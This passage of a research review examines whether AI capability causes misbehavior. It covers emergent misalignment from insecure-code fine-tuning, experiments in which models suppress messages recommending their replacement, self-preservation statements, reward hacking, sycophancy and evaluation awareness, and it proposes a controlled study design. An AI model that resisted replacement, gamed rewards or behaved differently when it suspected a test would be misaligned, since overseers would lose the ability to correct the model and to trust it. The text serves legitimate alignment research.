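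The fall for Sonnet 4 is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers focused on this task because it showed clear trends, and most results on their other safety tasks were flat or noisy. The questions also measured what models said about themselves, not what they did. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any preference about its survival. With a large reasoning budget, it often described some reluctance but also questioned whether that was real.

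More reasoning does not always mean more capability. When Gema and colleagues padded simple counting questions with irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. Researchers who vary a model's reasoning budget therefore have to check that the larger budget improved performance on the tasks in question. A larger budget also gives a model more opportunity to notice that it is being tested, so a change in conduct could come from evaluation awareness.

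### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Two models with the same misbehavior rate can behave quite differently. Suppose each misbehaves in 30% of its attempts across ten scenarios. One does so every time in three scenarios and never in the other seven, while the other does so in 30% of its attempts at every scenario. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these patterns by splitting error into two parts:

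$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average behavior is from the target, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from one another. If good behavior counts as 0 and misbehavior as 1, a model that misbehaves with probability $p$ in a scenario has a squared bias of $p^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. The first model's error of 0.3 is all squared bias, while the second model's is 0.09 squared bias and 0.21 variance, so variance makes up 70% of it. The researchers call this share error-incoherence.

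The researchers measured error-incoherence mostly for ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers and failed software tests, but also for multiple-choice safety questions. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones made fewer errors, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained models of several sizes from scratch to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance.

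Errors were also less consistent on questions where models reasoned for longer. The difficulty of those questions could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question by the same model. Attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning still had much higher error-incoherence, though their accuracy was similar. But when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

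Natural variation in reasoning length and the experiment that changed the reasoning budget give opposite results, even though the weights stayed the same in both. A likely reason is that a model writes more when it is already struggling, so long reasoning is partly a result of difficulty, while a larger budget may let the model catch mistakes. Holding the model fixed doesn't remove confounding if the model determines how long it reasons.

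To apply this method to misbehavior, researchers need to run each scenario many times. Otherwise, a rate that rises with capability could reflect either a firmer disposition to misbehave or more erratic behavior. The method also needs a clear target, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use for studying open-ended or hidden goals.

### The same fine-tuning at different sizes

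Researchers can also give models of different sizes the same additional training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) did this to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The study fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. It trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure content from that of fine-tuning in general.

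Each copy then completed 240 sentences three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect of insecure code is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. Across the 13 models, this effect correlated with model size at 0.67 (Fisher interval about 0.19 to 0.89).

Most of the correlation came from models with at least 200 billion weights. Among the nine smaller models, the correlation calculated from the published averages is only about 0.3, with an interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.8. Two of the four largest models were versions of the same DeepSeek model, so the four are not fully independent data points.

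The same results allow some comparisons within families. The table shows the average effect in points on the 10-point scale.

| Models | Smaller sizes | Largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.0 (4 billion), 0.3 (30 billion) | 1.1 (235 billion) |
| Llama 3.1, pretrained only | 0.1 (8 billion) | 1.5 (70 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3, with post-training | 0.2 (8 billion) | 0.0 (70 billion) |
| GPT-OSS | −1.0 (20 billion) | 0.2 (120 billion) |

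The effect grew with size in three of the four rows. But the two Llama models with 70 billion weights differed by 1.5 points, as much as the largest increase with size in the table. Post-training seems to have reduced the effect in Llama, but the post-trained DeepSeek-V3.1 was affected more than the pretrained version (3.7 compared with 1.8). A comparison that ignores post-training could therefore overstate or understate the effect of size.

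Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work by Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3 models on bad medical advice. The 32-billion-parameter model then gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Training the larger model on insecure code had no such effect. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical experiment, the correlation between model size and the effect on alignment was 0.90 across 12 models.

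Training differed between models even though the data was identical. The researchers chose the learning rate (how much the weights change at each step) separately for each model. Models also learned at different speeds. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of about 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. The remaining steps trained it on something it could already do. Some of the apparent effect of size may come from this extra training, and comparing models at equal progress on the task would help to check.

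The experiment gives good evidence that insecure code caused misalignment in particular models, because each model had its own secure-code control. The relationship between that effect and model size is still a correlation across 13 models, whose differences in size came with differences in developer, architecture and earlier training.

### Changing the circumstances instead of the model

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) kept each model unchanged and varied its situation. The researchers placed 23 models in 11 simulated environments that allowed unsanctioned behavior, such as suppressing a message that recommended replacing the AI. They varied 12 features of each environment independently wherever the scenario allowed. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model pursuing a goal. These included a conflict between the model's goal and people's wishes,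 and a threat to replace the model. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

With more than 600,000 samples, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behavior. For one model in one environment, the equation is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

Here $P$ is the probability of unsanctioned behavior, $b$ is a baseline, and each $c$ is the effect of one feature. Odds work well for behavior that is rare in some models and common in others. Doubling the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 33% rate to about 50%.

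Strategic features accounted for about half of what the 12 features explained, and between 30% and 70% for most models. When Järviniemi and colleagues divided the models into four groups by capability, the strategic share didn't clearly rise or fall across the groups. This is evidence against a strong version of the idea that misbehavior becomes more calculated as models improve. It provides little evidence about how often they misbehave, which the study was not designed to compare.

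More capable models responded more to goal conflicts. The largest effects were in the Claude 4.5 models, and much of the increase came from an environment in which the user asked for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When the request conflicted with the assistant's goal, these models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. Asking for clarification counted as unsanctioned behavior in the test, although it may have been reasonable caution.

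Comparing the four capability groups also raises the earlier problem of separating the effects of capability and developer. All three Meta models were in the least capable group, and all three Google models were in the next one up. Adding irrelevant text increased unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and hardly affected Google's. These differences could look like an effect of capability if the models were compared only by group, but the researchers concluded that developer explained them better.

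The researchers saw almost no unsanctioned behavior at first and had to adjust the environments to produce more, which could have biased the results. If they had adjusted only the version with a threat to the AI, removing the threat would probably have lowered the rate of unsanctioned behavior even if threats had no effect, because they would have tuned everything else to work with the threat. They reduced this bias by testing each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. The results may still not carry over to ordinary use, especially since the Claude 4.5 models often mentioned that they might be in a test.

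### Repeated runs and predictions for larger models

Researchers who choose the training recipe can rule out many confounders, but chance still affects each run. Training software uses random numbers, for instance to order the data, and a different starting number, or seed, gives a different model. Schreiber and Goldstein found significant emergent misalignment in five open models, but three of them showed it with only one of two seeds.

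A single run can also create a false trend. Canale measured how much training it took to correct each Qwen2.5 model's excessive agreement with users. The first run on the largest model barely reached the target and used far more examples than the next two smaller models. With that run, the computation needed appeared to grow faster than model size, as size to the power 1.22, among models with at least 7 billion weights. Two more runs on the largest model reached the target after only 128 to 256 examples, and including them reduced the exponent to 0.93.

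Even repeated runs on small models may not predict how large ones behave. Across all the Qwen2.5 sizes, the computing power needed to correct false answers was almost constant. But among models with at least 7 billion parameters, it grew by roughly 55% with each doubling in size, though this estimate was very uncertain.

An effect can also reverse as models get larger. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined training meant to make models behave consistently. Among models with 7 billion to 20 billion weights, the training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion, it reduced reward hacking in no runs and increased it by 23% on average. The test at 70 billion used only ten runs for each kind of misbehavior, but that is enough to make extrapolating from the smaller models look unreliable.

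### A study that could test the claim

A more decisive study would apply every post-training method to models of every size. Eshuijs and colleagues did a small version of this to find out why larger chat models exploited users less in the life-coaching setting. Two pretrained-only models with 7 billion weights exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so safety training, not size alone, evidently reduced exploitation in the larger chat models.

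A full version could use the following design.

| What the researchers vary | Levels |
|---|---|
| Lineage | Six, with separate pretraining and no known shared teacher |
| Size | Three per lineage, starting from pretrained weights |
| Graders for reinforcement learning | Sound, or easy to fool |
| Safety training | With or without |
| Seed | Three for each combination |

This comes to 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3, or 216 training runs. Because every size gets all four recipes, size and post-training are uncorrelated by design. The researchers would still need to measure capability after post-training, since the recipes may change it.

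Capability increases with pretraining as well as with model size. In lineages with public checkpoints, the researchers could add an earlier checkpoint of the largest model that scores about the same on benchmarks as the finished middle-sized model. If the two also misbehave at similar rates after the same post-training, that would support the claim that capability itself affects misbehavior. If their rates differ, size or the amount of pretraining affects misbehavior in some way other than through capability.

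The researchers would score misbehavior only in scenarios that models of every size had shown they could manage, and would record attempts, successes and damage separately. They would also vary how realistic each scenario is. If the relationship between size and misbehavior changed with realism, evaluation awareness would be a plausible reason.

The number of lineages limits precision more than the number of seeds does. Suppose the change in misbehavior from the smallest size to the largest varies among lineages with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 8. With $L$ lineages and $k$ runs at each size in each lineage, the standard error of the average change is

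$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\left(6^2 + \frac{2 \times 8^2}{k}\right)}$$

Six lineages with 12 runs at each size give a 95% interval of about 7.2 points either way. Quadrupling the number of seeds narrows it only to 6.5, while doubling the number of lineages narrows it to 4.3. Twelve lineages with one seed per combination would need fewer runs than the original design, 144, and give an interval of 5.2. But single seeds would make it hard to tell real differences between lineages from chance, and there may not be twelve suitable lineages with independent origins.

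The amount of compute needed seems manageable for open models. Canale's main experiment, with 67 runs on models of up to 72 billion weights, took 68 GPU-hours. Those runs trained only small add-ons to the weights, and reinforcement learning would take much more compute. Even if each run took a hundred times as many GPU-hours, 216 runs would take about 22,000.

Each meaning of "capability drives misbehavior" predicts a different result.

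| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| More capable models will misbehave more, whatever the cause | A line fitted to released models predicts the scores of later releases |
| Capability supplies the means | All sizes try equally often, but larger ones succeed more, and giving small models the difficult step closes the gap |
| Training that raises capability changes dispositions | Models try more often after that training, even in scenarios they could already manage |
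| Capability makes each act more harmful | All sizes misbehave equally often, but larger ones do more damage each time |

The experiment cannot show whether the forecast is right, because the forecast depends on which recipes companies choose, and here the researchers would choose them. It could test the other three claims. For the claim about dispositions, the most useful comparison is between the two kinds of grader. If reinforcement learning raises capability by similar amounts with both, but attempts to misbehave increase only with graders that are easy to fool, then the graders cause the increase and higher capability alone is not enough. If attempts increase with both kinds of grader, and also with model size under every recipe, the evidence that capability itself causes them becomes much stronger.

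Since an average can hide opposite effects, the researchers should publish the result for each lineage. They could also test whether the results extend to larger models by predicting the misbehavior rate of the largest model in each lineage from the two smaller ones, and publishing the prediction before running the largest. If these predictions failed, nobody should use the same trend to forecast the behavior of a much larger commercial model. A company with unreleased models could run the same test on its own lineage, where it knows the full training recipe and can train the next size.
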